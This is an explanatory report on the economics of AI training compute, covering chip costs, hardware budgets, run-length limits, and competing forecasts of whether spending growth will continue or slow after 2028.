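# How far AI compute spending could scale: chip costs, budgets and the training compute they buy

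## What determines how much training compute a budget buys

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated statistics page from the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of that growth came from developers spending more on hardware, and some came from each dollar of hardware buying more computing. How far training compute can still grow depends on what AI chips cost and how much companies can spend on them.

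A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the long calculation that sets them. The computers pass text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

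### From wafer to data centre

Developers finish such a run in months by using tens of thousands of AI chips at once. These processors are built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the computation in training. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes their manufacture. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip for one process node, a manufacturing generation with a nominal name such as 3 nm. The factory starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material the pattern leaves exposed. Hundreds of steps build up trillions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

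The factory processes each wafer whole, so its costs are per wafer, regardless of how many chips the wafer holds. A second plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies and tests them. Some have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. Defects make the usable dies more expensive, because the cost of a usable die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of dies that work.

A processor die also needs fast memory close by. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This step, called advanced packaging, joins them closely enough to work as one device, and buyers know the finished package as an AI chip. HBM is the package's most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

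Assemblers put these packages on boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. One Nvidia rack holds 72 chips on about half a square metre of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts. This produces too much heat for air cooling, so the data centre pipes liquid across the chips. Epoch AI's estimates of chip production costs include the die, memory, packaging and board, but exclude network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land. A training system needs all of these, so cheaper fabrication would lower only part of the cost of a training run.

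### Four factors

The compute that a run receives is a product of four quantities:

> training compute = hardware budget × performance per dollar × run length × share of peak speed achieved

The hardware budget is the purchase price of the training system. Performance per dollar is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, and run length is the duration of training in seconds. Utilisation, the last factor, is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

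A budget of $1 billion buys about 29,400 Nvidia H100s at their 2022 release price of $34,000, if all of it goes to chips. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so together they peak at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The 40% utilisation figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which assumed it when comparing large training runs with the machines available. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Epoch AI found that utilisation has risen only slightly, with a trend of 1.1× a year among the 22 models with usable estimates. Raising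 utilisation from 40% to 100% would multiply compute by 2.5, but that gain could not be repeated.

### The split in growth rates

Training compute is the product of several factors, including hardware budget, performance per dollar and the length of training runs, so its growth rate is the product of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that performance per dollar, for the average dollar spent on AI chips, has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. In a separate analysis of 38 frontier models, Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 1.49 × 1.4 leaves growth of about 2.4× a year from the other factors, mostly larger hardware budgets.

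| Factor | Growth per year | Period | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | 25% |
| Run length | 1.4× | since 2020 | 21% |
| Remainder, mostly larger budgets | 2.4× | by division | 54% |
| Training compute | 5× | since 2020 | 100% |

The shares in the last column compare logarithms, the usual way to apportion growth among factors that multiply.

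This split is approximate. The series for performance per dollar starts three years after the other two, and the earlier years may have been different. The 90% interval on the fivefold figure is 4× to 6×, which alone would put the remainder anywhere from 1.9× to 2.9×. Counting the small rise in utilisation separately would lower the remainder to about 2.2×. Data on closed frontier models have also been limited since early 2025.

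Direct evidence on hardware costs gives a somewhat lower figure. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones rose 1.9× a year between 2019 and early 2025. But their sample includes both company and government machines, and the performance of government machines grew more slowly (1.9× a year, against 2.7× for companies). Hardware costs therefore plausibly rose somewhat faster than 1.9× a year for the companies that train frontier models.

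Growth in training compute can also be broken down by counting chips instead of dollars. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips per run had grown 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and run length 1.53×. The number of chips therefore contributed about 40% of the growth, the largest share of the three. That figure probably understates the contribution of spending, because newer chips also cost more. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, so some of the gain in speed per chip also came from larger budgets.

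### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Of the factors in the table, run length has the clearest ceiling. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived it from a simple choice. A developer has a fixed sum of money and wants a model finished by a date *T*. It must pick a start date *S*. Waiting buys better hardware but leaves less time to use it. If performance per dollar grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the compute accumulated by the deadline is proportional to

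> e^(gS) × (T − S)

which is largest when the run lasts T − S = 1/g. At the hardware trend they used, with *g* at 0.281 a year, the best length is about 3.6 years. A run that starts earlier loses to one that starts later on faster machines.

Algorithmic progress greatly shortens the longest worthwhile training run, because developers largely commit to a training recipe at the start and a later run can use a better one. In the formula, the rate of algorithmic progress adds to *g*. Assuming algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35× a year, Epoch AI estimated the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a one-year limit instead,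 which puts the date around 2029.

The ceiling on run length is soft because the model assumes smooth, predictable progress, and a developer who expected progress to slow would have reason to train for longer. But even if hardware performance per dollar stopped improving, the same formula would still give a limit of about 11 months, because algorithmic progress accounts for most of the incentive to wait. Uncertainty, hardware failures and pressure to release products all favour shorter runs. Even if the 3.6-year limit applied, run lengths that start at 8.6 months and grow 1.4× a year would reach it in about five years.

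If run length stops growing while the other rates hold, training compute grows about 3.6× a year, down from 5×. Epoch AI estimated a similar 3.2× from a regression on frontier models, with every run set to last exactly one year. To keep the fivefold pace, developers would have to raise hardware budgets about 3.4× a year instead of 2.4×. They would need more chips whether they built larger clusters or spread one run across several, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

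### The cost of a run, a developer's bill and industry capex

The budget in the formula is the price of a whole training system. Published figures for "compute spending" usually measure something else, and they differ by a factor of ten or more.

The cost of a single run covers only the time the run occupies the hardware. Denain and Wu calculate it by converting FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, the 100-day run in the example above, which uses 71 million chip-hours, would cost roughly $105 million to $210 million. The chips cost $1 billion to buy, but they are used for other work after the run. A run's cost rises with both the size of the system and the time it is in use. Multiplying their growth rates, 2.4 × 1.4, gives about 3.4× a year, which would largely account for the faster growth that Epoch AI reports for training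 costs, 3.5× a year.

A developer's yearly compute bill is much larger than the cost of its biggest training run. It also covers experiments, synthetic data, models that are never released, and inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. They found that final runs also took a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (about 23%) and Z.ai (about 12%). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that inference took around half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. It also reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, though that sum covers more than the training of a single model.

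Industry capital expenditure (capex) is what cloud companies and other owners spend on data centres, servers and chips that will last for years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that it would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Much of that capacity serves recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and their payments help to repay the capex of the companies they rent from, so adding those payments to industry capex counts the same chips twice.

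A developer can acquire a larger share of the world's chips and devote a larger share of its own chips to one run, so training compute can grow faster than the chip industry for a while. Once both shares reach 100%, a larger run requires a larger total stock of computing. Long-term growth therefore depends on hardware budgets and performance per dollar.

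## The case that far more compute is affordable

Optimists hold that hardware budgets and performance per dollar can both still grow a great deal. Their case took shape in 2021 as two claims. The first is that physics does not require chips to be expensive, so fabrication could in principle become far cheaper. The second is that governments, rich individuals and companies could spend far more on training one model than anyone had by then. Both claims are about what might be possible, with no dates attached, so they are hard to refute and hard to use when planning a budget for 2028.

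### Why chips might not have to be expensive

Producing a chip takes more than 20 weeks, and much of the work requires near-atomic precision. In the most advanced lithography machines, a laser hits each tiny droplet of tin twice to produce ultraviolet light of the right wavelength. Mirrors polished to less than an atom's width then direct that light onto the wafer. Optimists argue that chips are expensive because they are built this way, and that other ways of building at the same scale cost almost nothing.

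The case draws on the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, in which he argued that shrinking things makes them easier to mass-produce and therefore cheaper. The main example is living cells, whose molecular machines assemble nanometre-scale structures in numbers large enough to form a tree. Television screens are a commercial example. A screen has detailed circuitry across its whole surface but costs far less per square millimetre than a processor. Manufacturers can often print a screen's circuits by depositing droplets on a flat panel, whereas a chip factory builds up some layers one atom's thickness at a time and grinds surfaces flat before adding more.

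Cells show that cheap nanoscale construction is possible, and cheap large-area circuitry already exists in screens. But cells do not build wired logic that switches billions of times a second, and screen circuits are far coarser than those of a processor. The optimists concede that if anyone could print a high-end processor like a screen, the industry would already be doing it. They mention stamping methods as possible ways to do this, but don't claim that any of them will work.

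### What $10 billion would buy

The optimists called $10 billion for one model a modest assumption compared with what people were already spending or could spend. NASA had put well over $40 billion into its Space Launch System rocket, including the capsule and ground equipment. TSMC was investing $100 billion over three years in new factories, and Elon Musk was worth around $300 billion. The optimists then worked out what $10 billion would buy.

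The optimists assigned $2 billion of the $10 billion budget to wafers, enough for 100,000 at about $20,000 each for a leading-edge process, and the remaining $8 billion to everything else in the machine. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes each wafer into a single processor, so the budget would buy 100,000 of its devices. Cerebras had described a cluster of 1,000 as enough to train a very large model in a year. As a check, the optimists looked at Aurora, an American government supercomputer with about 50,000 large GPUs and an estimated price of $500 million. At the same price per GPU, $10 billion would buy a million GPUs.

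The example is slightly inconsistent. It puts a complete wafer-scale machine at roughly $100,000 and the wafer at 10% of that, but a $20,000 wafer is 20% of $100,000. If the 10% share is right, each machine costs $200,000 and the budget buys 50,000 machines.

The example also equates 100,000 wafers with about half a month's output from a $12 billion factory, which implies 200,000 wafers a month. Capacity figures in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 chapter by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, are much lower. He estimates that a new TSMC "Gigafab" costs around $20 billion and makes 100,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, a $12 billion factory would make 60,000 a month and need about seven weeks to fill the order. TSMC's entire 5 nm capacity in 2024 was only a little over 150,000 wafers a month. The example therefore overstates the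 factory's output by a factor of about three, but one large factory could still make $2 billion of wafers in a couple of months.

The price of everything other than the wafer matters more. Aschenbrenner assumes that one wafer yields roughly 35 H100s, so 100,000 wafers would yield 3.5 million. A $10 billion budget would then allow about $2,900 per chip, including the rest of the machine. At the H100's release price of $34,000, $10 billion buys about 294,000 chips and leaves nothing for servers or buildings.

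The difference in training compute is equally large. In a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, 3.5 million H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 24 times the compute used for Grok 4. The 294,000 bought at the release price perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. The example allows $4 of other costs for each dollar of wafer, for a total of $5. At the H100's release price, a buyer paid almost $60 for each dollar of wafer. The optimistic figure therefore depends on buyers paying close to the cost of manufacture, and cheaper wafers alone would not lower prices that far.

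### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner's case for larger budgets doesn't rely on cheaper fabrication. He assumes that performance per dollar improves by about 35% a year and expects that pace to slow, if anything. He then projects that the largest training clusters will keep growing a little over threefold a year until the end of the decade. He measures their size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

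| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of that cluster | Power | AI investment worldwide in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | about $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | about $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | about $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | about $8 trillion |

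He starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which he estimates was equivalent to 10,000 H100s and cost $500 million. By 2030 the largest cluster would be 10,000 times bigger and cost at least 2,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending would account for more than 80% of the growth.

Aschenbrenner argues that revenue can justify these sums, since each tenfold increase in AI investment had so far produced the returns needed for the next. He expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about the middle of 2026. He reasoned that it would be enough for a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers to buy an AI add-on at $100 a month, which would bring in $140 billion a year. In the longer term, he compares AI investment with the tens of trillions of dollars that employers pay white-collar workers every year. Revenue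 from a system able to do even a fraction of their work could cover the cost of a trillion-dollar cluster.

He also cites precedents. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo programme peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP each, or roughly $100 billion a year at today's scale. British investors put about 40% of a year's GDP into railways over the 1840s, the equivalent of $11 trillion in the United States now. Spending $1 trillion a year on AI would take about 3% of American GDP, compared with the average of 4% of British GDP a year that went into the railways.

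These precedents make $1 trillion a year look achievable, but they give much less support to the $8 trillion at the end of his table. By the same conversion, that is almost 30% of American GDP in a single year, several times the rate of the railway boom. Investors outside America would supply part of the money, but no private building programme on his list comes close to that scale. His examples that do are wartime borrowing and China's investment rate, which covers every road, factory and apartment block built there.

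Governments could also pay for compute. Epoch AI estimated that a unified American "AI Manhattan Project" could make a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by the end of 2027, a scale it had otherwise considered for the end of the decade. As a share of GDP, the project would cost less per year than NASA did during Apollo. Pooling the country's computing under one organisation would alone bring the date forward by about a year.

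### How the forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that he turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, which now manages billions of dollars.

So far, though, he has underestimated spending. His figure for 2026 was about $500 billion worldwide. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026), who keeps a running tally of cloud companies' spending, put the 2026 capex plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone at $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of that buys things unrelated to AI. But in *Tracking Trillions*, Goldman Sachs analysts Lee and Greenbaum (2026) estimated AI spending alone at $765 billion across all companies, based on Wall Street's expectations of Nvidia's sales. The $10 billion in the 2021 example is now about five days' capex for the four companies, although only a small part of such spending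 goes to any one training run.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of more than $1 trillion for 2027 also fits the estimates so far. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies' capex could reach $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), though that total again includes some spending on things other than AI.

The hardware has also arrived roughly on schedule. He estimated that manufacturers would ship 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024. If shipments doubled in 2025, as he assumed investment would, the two years' shipments would total 15 to 30 million. Epoch AI put the world's stock at around 20 million.

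Revenue has fallen behind his schedule. In the spring of 2026, the highest annualized revenue at any company was about $60 billion, and he expected $100 billion by the middle of the year. The forecast was off by less than a factor of two, which is respectable given that it relied on revenue doubling every six months. The shortfall still matters because he expected companies to spend several times more once they saw that revenue.

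Most of the growth in Aschenbrenner's table is still to come. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is close to Aschenbrenner's assumption that spending doubles every year. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, growth slows abruptly. Spending reaches $1.6 trillion in 2031, which implies growth of about 16% a year, and totals $7.6 trillion over the six years from 2026. Aschenbrenner expects more than that in 2030 alone. Lee and Greenbaum offer their model as a scenario rather than a forecast, and they do not try to predict demand for AI. The two paths are still too close in 2026 to tell apart using spending to date.

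### Would electricity become the main cost?

Soon after the 2021 argument appeared, one critic suggested that electricity costs could weaken it. Within about ten years, hardware might account for less than a tenth of the cost of training the largest models. Most of the rest would go on electricity, upkeep and rent, so cheaper chips would save very little.

The proponents replied that energy was already a significant cost but would not be the dominant one during the 2020s. They expected transistors to keep improving until about 2028, which would keep power use in check, and conceded that energy becomes a greater concern after that. They added that the world knows how to produce more energy if someone pays for it. They estimated that even the 100,000 wafer-sized processors would need only about as much power as the largest solar farms then produced. That comparison somewhat understates the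 difficulty, because a solar farm reaches its rated output only in strong sun and a training cluster also needs power at night.

At today's chip prices, the figures support the reply. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate of 1,400 watts for each H100, including its share of cooling, networking and storage. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to about 61,000 kilowatt-hours, or $9,200 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip costs $34,000, so electricity is about a fifth of the combined cost. But if cheaper fabrication cut the chip's price to a tenth, electricity would make up almost three-quarters. The objection therefore becomes stronger as chips get cheaper, which is what the first optimistic claim predicts.

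Buildings have the same effect, since their cost depends on how much power the chips draw. Lee and Greenbaum assume that each megawatt requires $15 million of data centre and $2.5 million of new generating capacity. For a 3,000-watt processor that costs $80,500 with its share of the server, this adds about $52,500, which would not fall even if the silicon were free.

However, cheap silicon could save some energy. Chip designers run their fastest products well above their most efficient speed, so the last gains in performance use a disproportionate amount of power. If silicon cost little, a developer could buy more chips and run each one more slowly, getting more operations from the same electricity. The proponents of the 2021 argument made this point and acknowledged that the gain is limited, since a few years of exponential growth would use it up.

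Developers can also build more power plants, as Aschenbrenner recommends. He thinks power is probably the tightest limit on supply and natural gas is the quickest remedy. Generating 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, a tenth of the price of the cluster he projects for 2030. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his predictions, reports that Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5 GW site in Louisiana. The United States had more than 250 GW of new gas capacity in development, though developers do not finish every plant they plan.

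### What the case has to assume

To make fabrication cheaper, someone would have to turn a physically plausible method into a factory process with enough precision and yield to compete with existing factories. The savings would also have to extend beyond the processor die to HBM and packaging.

This case depends on manufacturers expanding supply when money arrives. Aschenbrenner calculated that AI chips used 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2024. On his path, they would need all of that capacity by about 2028 and four times as much by 2030. TSMC had taken five years to double in size, and it would have to grow at least twice as fast and build dozens of Gigafabs. The full expansion, including memory and packaging, could cost more than $1 trillion. He doubted that TSMC would try, because the company expected AI demand to grow by only 50% a year. If factories do not keep up, developers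 with larger budgets will bid against one another for the same chips, and Aschenbrenner warned that scarcity could make GPUs more expensive.

The larger numbers depend mostly on the assumption that funding will be available. A trillion-dollar cluster needs no breakthrough in chip fabrication, but investors would have to double their spending every year until 2030. To sustain that, either AI revenue would have to catch up, or governments and investors would have to pay for several years of growth before seeing returns.

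## The case that growth slows once budgets stop multiplying

Sceptics doubt that investors will keep doubling their spending for long, and expect training compute to grow much more slowly once they stop. In 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the largest training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion by 2024. That is roughly a thousandfold increase. Another thousandfold increase would raise the price of one system to more than $4 trillion, or about 14% of American GDP, and a third would raise it far above the value of everything the world produces in a year.

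The past increase looks even steeper from some starting points. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) put the cost of training a single frontier model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024. Repeating that 200,000-fold rise would take the cost to $40 trillion. But AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, probably used about $10 million of computing, according to Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). The rise from there to $200 million is only about twentyfold.

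### Nesov's projection

Vladimir Nesov, on the forum LessWrong, estimated when growth would slow and by how much. He starts with training systems built two years apart and assumes each run lasts three and a half months at 40% utilisation. The 2026 row is a forecast he made in 2025.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | not estimated |
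| 2024 | 100,000 H100s (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest system grows about 3.55× a year. Some of that growth comes from better hardware. An H100 system costs about $45,000 per chip, including networking and buildings. A Blackwell system, Nvidia's next generation, costs about $55,000 per chip, and each chip is 2.5 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore improves about 1.42× a year, close to the longer trend of 1.39×. Budgets rise 2.35× a year over the same two years and account for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

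Extending these trends to 2028 gives a system that costs $140 billion and can train a model with about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4. Nesov considers that price borderline plausible. By 2030 the price would be $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. He therefore holds the budget at $140 billion after 2028. From then on, training systems improve only as fast as performance per dollar, at about 1.4× a year. They had grown about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and the time needed to repeat that is

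> ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

which takes the projection to about 2050. A tenfold increase in compute, which used to take less than two years, would take almost seven.

The wait depends heavily on the hardware trend. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49× a year, it falls to about 19 years. At 1.3× it rises to 29 years, and at 1.2× to almost 42. Even the fastest of these rates leaves growth far below 3.55× a year.

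Up to 2028, Nesov is no more cautious than Aschenbrenner. He projects a system equal to about 15 million H100s that year, while Aschenbrenner projects a more expensive cluster equal to 10 million. In 2030, the same $140 billion would buy about 30 million H100-equivalents, compared with Aschenbrenner's 100 million. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* falls between them, with an estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Nesov's flat budget would allow about half that in 2030, so most of the disagreement is about the 2030s.

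In a 2026 update, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov put a leading model of that year, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a third of what he had expected the Abilene site to make possible. He has also lowered his estimate for a 2028 model, to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would then have grown 1,000-fold since GPT-4, and another 1,000-fold increase at 1.4× a year would take about 20 years.

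### Cheaper chips and richer companies

Readers objected that Nesov's costs include Nvidia's large profit margins. Google already avoids them by designing its own chips, and other developers could do the same. Nesov replied that developers would still build a $140 billion system, but with more chips in it. He estimated that removing almost all of the margin would cut the full cost of an H100 system by about 60%, so the same money would buy 2.5 times the compute. Hardware progress of 1.4× a year would deliver the same gain in less than three years. A price cut before 2029 would speed up the rapid growth and make the later slowdown look sharper.

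Longer training runs would also give a one-time boost. Extending them from three and a half months to the 8.6-month limit that Epoch AI estimated would multiply compute by about 2.5, again worth less than three years.

Slow growth in budgets would help more, because the gains would accumulate. Nesov conceded that assuming flat budgets is an oversimplification, since AI companies would grow richer as the economy adopted their products. His rough guide was the dot-com boom, when the largest telecoms projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion of capex a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies' yearly capex similarly tripled after 2028, and one training system cost two years of capex, a system in 2050 would cost $840 billion. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive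 around 2045 instead of 2050. Nesov thought bankruptcies in the early 2030s would precede the recovery.

His $80 billion figure was soon out of date. The four biggest spenders plan an average of more than $180 billion each in capex for 2026, at least seven times the cost of the largest dot-com projects. This makes a permanent limit near $140 billion harder to defend, though it doesn't show that spending will keep rising after 2028.

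One commenter estimated compute growth from the supply side. He expected chip production to grow 1.3× a year and the computing done per square millimetre of chip to grow 1.2×, which together give about 1.56× a year. Nesov's revised estimate is nearly the same, about 1.54× a year, with budgets growing 1.1× and performance per dollar 1.4×. Both estimates are guesses about the next two decades, so their agreement is weak evidence. At either rate, compute would take a little over five years to grow tenfold.

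### Earlier forecasts of a spending limit

People have predicted since at least 2018 that AI developers would run out of money. That year OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold since 2012, or about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers had found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it could last several more years, since the world was spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

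Carey replied two months later. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, that cost would reach $20 billion in about four years. He took $20 billion as the limit for a private company because Amazon and Google each spent roughly that much a year on all their research and development. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP, or $200 billion, could keep up with the growth for five or six years. Even a 1,000-fold fall in the price of computing, beyond the normal trend, would add only three or four years.

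The tenfold trend ended sooner than that. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, and its final training run cost perhaps $4.6 million. Carey was right that the trend could not last, but developers slowed down when they were still thousands of times below his limit on private spending, so affordability cannot explain the slowdown.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the old trend to show why it had to break. At cloud prices, the largest training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, by October 2022. It would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024 and American GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every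 two years, the cost would pass GDP by May 2027. Chips would run out too, since by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI processor in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun, and they were right. GPT-4 used about a quarter of the compute that the old trend implied for the end of 2021, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that growth had slowed at the start of the 2020s. Lohn and Musser's estimate for GPT-4 was also good. They expected it to take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, while Nesov puts it at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it cost more than $100 million. They also expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, but developers went on to raise training compute about fivefold a year.

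Later forecasters assumed slower growth and set later dates. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates when the compute for one training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP. Extending past growth gives 2032. The paper's best guess is 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062, because it assumes cost growth will slow to about 1.6× a year. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports a warning from Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the hardware cost of training one model could exceed American GDP around the mid-2030s. The same article gives an Epoch AI extrapolation that reaches $140 billion in 2030. If costs kept tripling every year, as they had been, they would reach $34 trillion by 2035, which is consistent with Heim's date.

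The table compares these limits with the purchase price of the largest training systems, using Nesov's estimates for 2024 and 2026.

| Forecast | Limit | When the trend would reach it | Has the price of one system passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | $3.5 billion (National Ignition Facility) | October 2022 | Yes, in 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | $13.25 billion (Higgs boson) | May 2023 | Yes, with Abilene |
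| Carey | $20 billion (private) | 2022–2023 | Yes, with Abilene |
| Carey | $200 billion (government) | 2023–2024 | No |
| Epoch AI | $233 billion (1% of GDP) | 2032, or 2040 as a best guess | No |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 billion (a year of Apollo) | October 2024 | No |
| Lohn and Musser | American GDP | June 2026 | No |
| Heim | American GDP | mid-2030s | No |

This comparison overstates spending relative to the limits in the table, because most of the forecasts were for the cost of a single run, not a whole system. At the H100 rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion. At those prices, even the largest run that Nesov estimates for 2026 would cost less than every limit in the table.

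Still, forecasters repeatedly underestimated what companies would pay, and the only limits not yet reached are those on the scale of national budgets. Carey's $20 billion is now about a ninth of the average capex plan among the four largest spenders. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to 1.6× a year, but *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found that costs were still growing about 2.8× a year. Bruegel thought that worldwide spending on AI hardware could exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s, but Lee and Greenbaum's estimate of AI spending in 2026 is already more than three-quarters of that.

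### What could prevent the slowdown

The case for a slowdown depends on a funding ceiling, but not on that ceiling being $140 billion. If the ceiling were ten times as high, budgets growing 2.35× a year would reach it less than three years later. Training systems would be about 25 times as fast by then, but growth would still drop to the pace of hardware improvement. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth could also slow before budgets reach a ceiling.

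The ceiling depends on how much AI can earn. Nesov reasons that a product mildly useful to everyone brings in about $100 billion a year, judging by today's technology giants. If AI could do a large share of people's jobs, revenue could reach trillions, and his ceiling would no longer apply. He also expects a shortage of text to reduce the benefits of larger runs. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP could ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers could repeat the text or train on video, but neither is certain to work as well. Nesov does not particularly expect the long slowdown, but he cannot rule it out.

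The projection to 2050 also depends on performance per dollar improving at its past rate. One commenter pointed out that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so hardware progress might almost stop if spending on chips stopped growing. Nesov answered that the trend had survived many changes in the underlying technology, and that the spending of the 2020s might still produce improvements in the 2030s. If hardware progress did stop, the slowdown would be worse than he projected.

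Much cheaper fabrication would have the opposite effect. A tenfold cut in the cost of a complete training system would equal almost seven years of progress at 1.4× a year. But manufacturers would have to repeat that cut about every 22 months to maintain the earlier pace on a flat budget.

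## How smaller transistors made computing cheaper, and where that stopped

For about half a century, each dollar bought more computing mainly because transistors kept getting cheaper. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, compares Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, with a Core i5 from its 14 nm process. The price per transistor fell 60,000-fold between the two, which means it halved about every 2.8 years.

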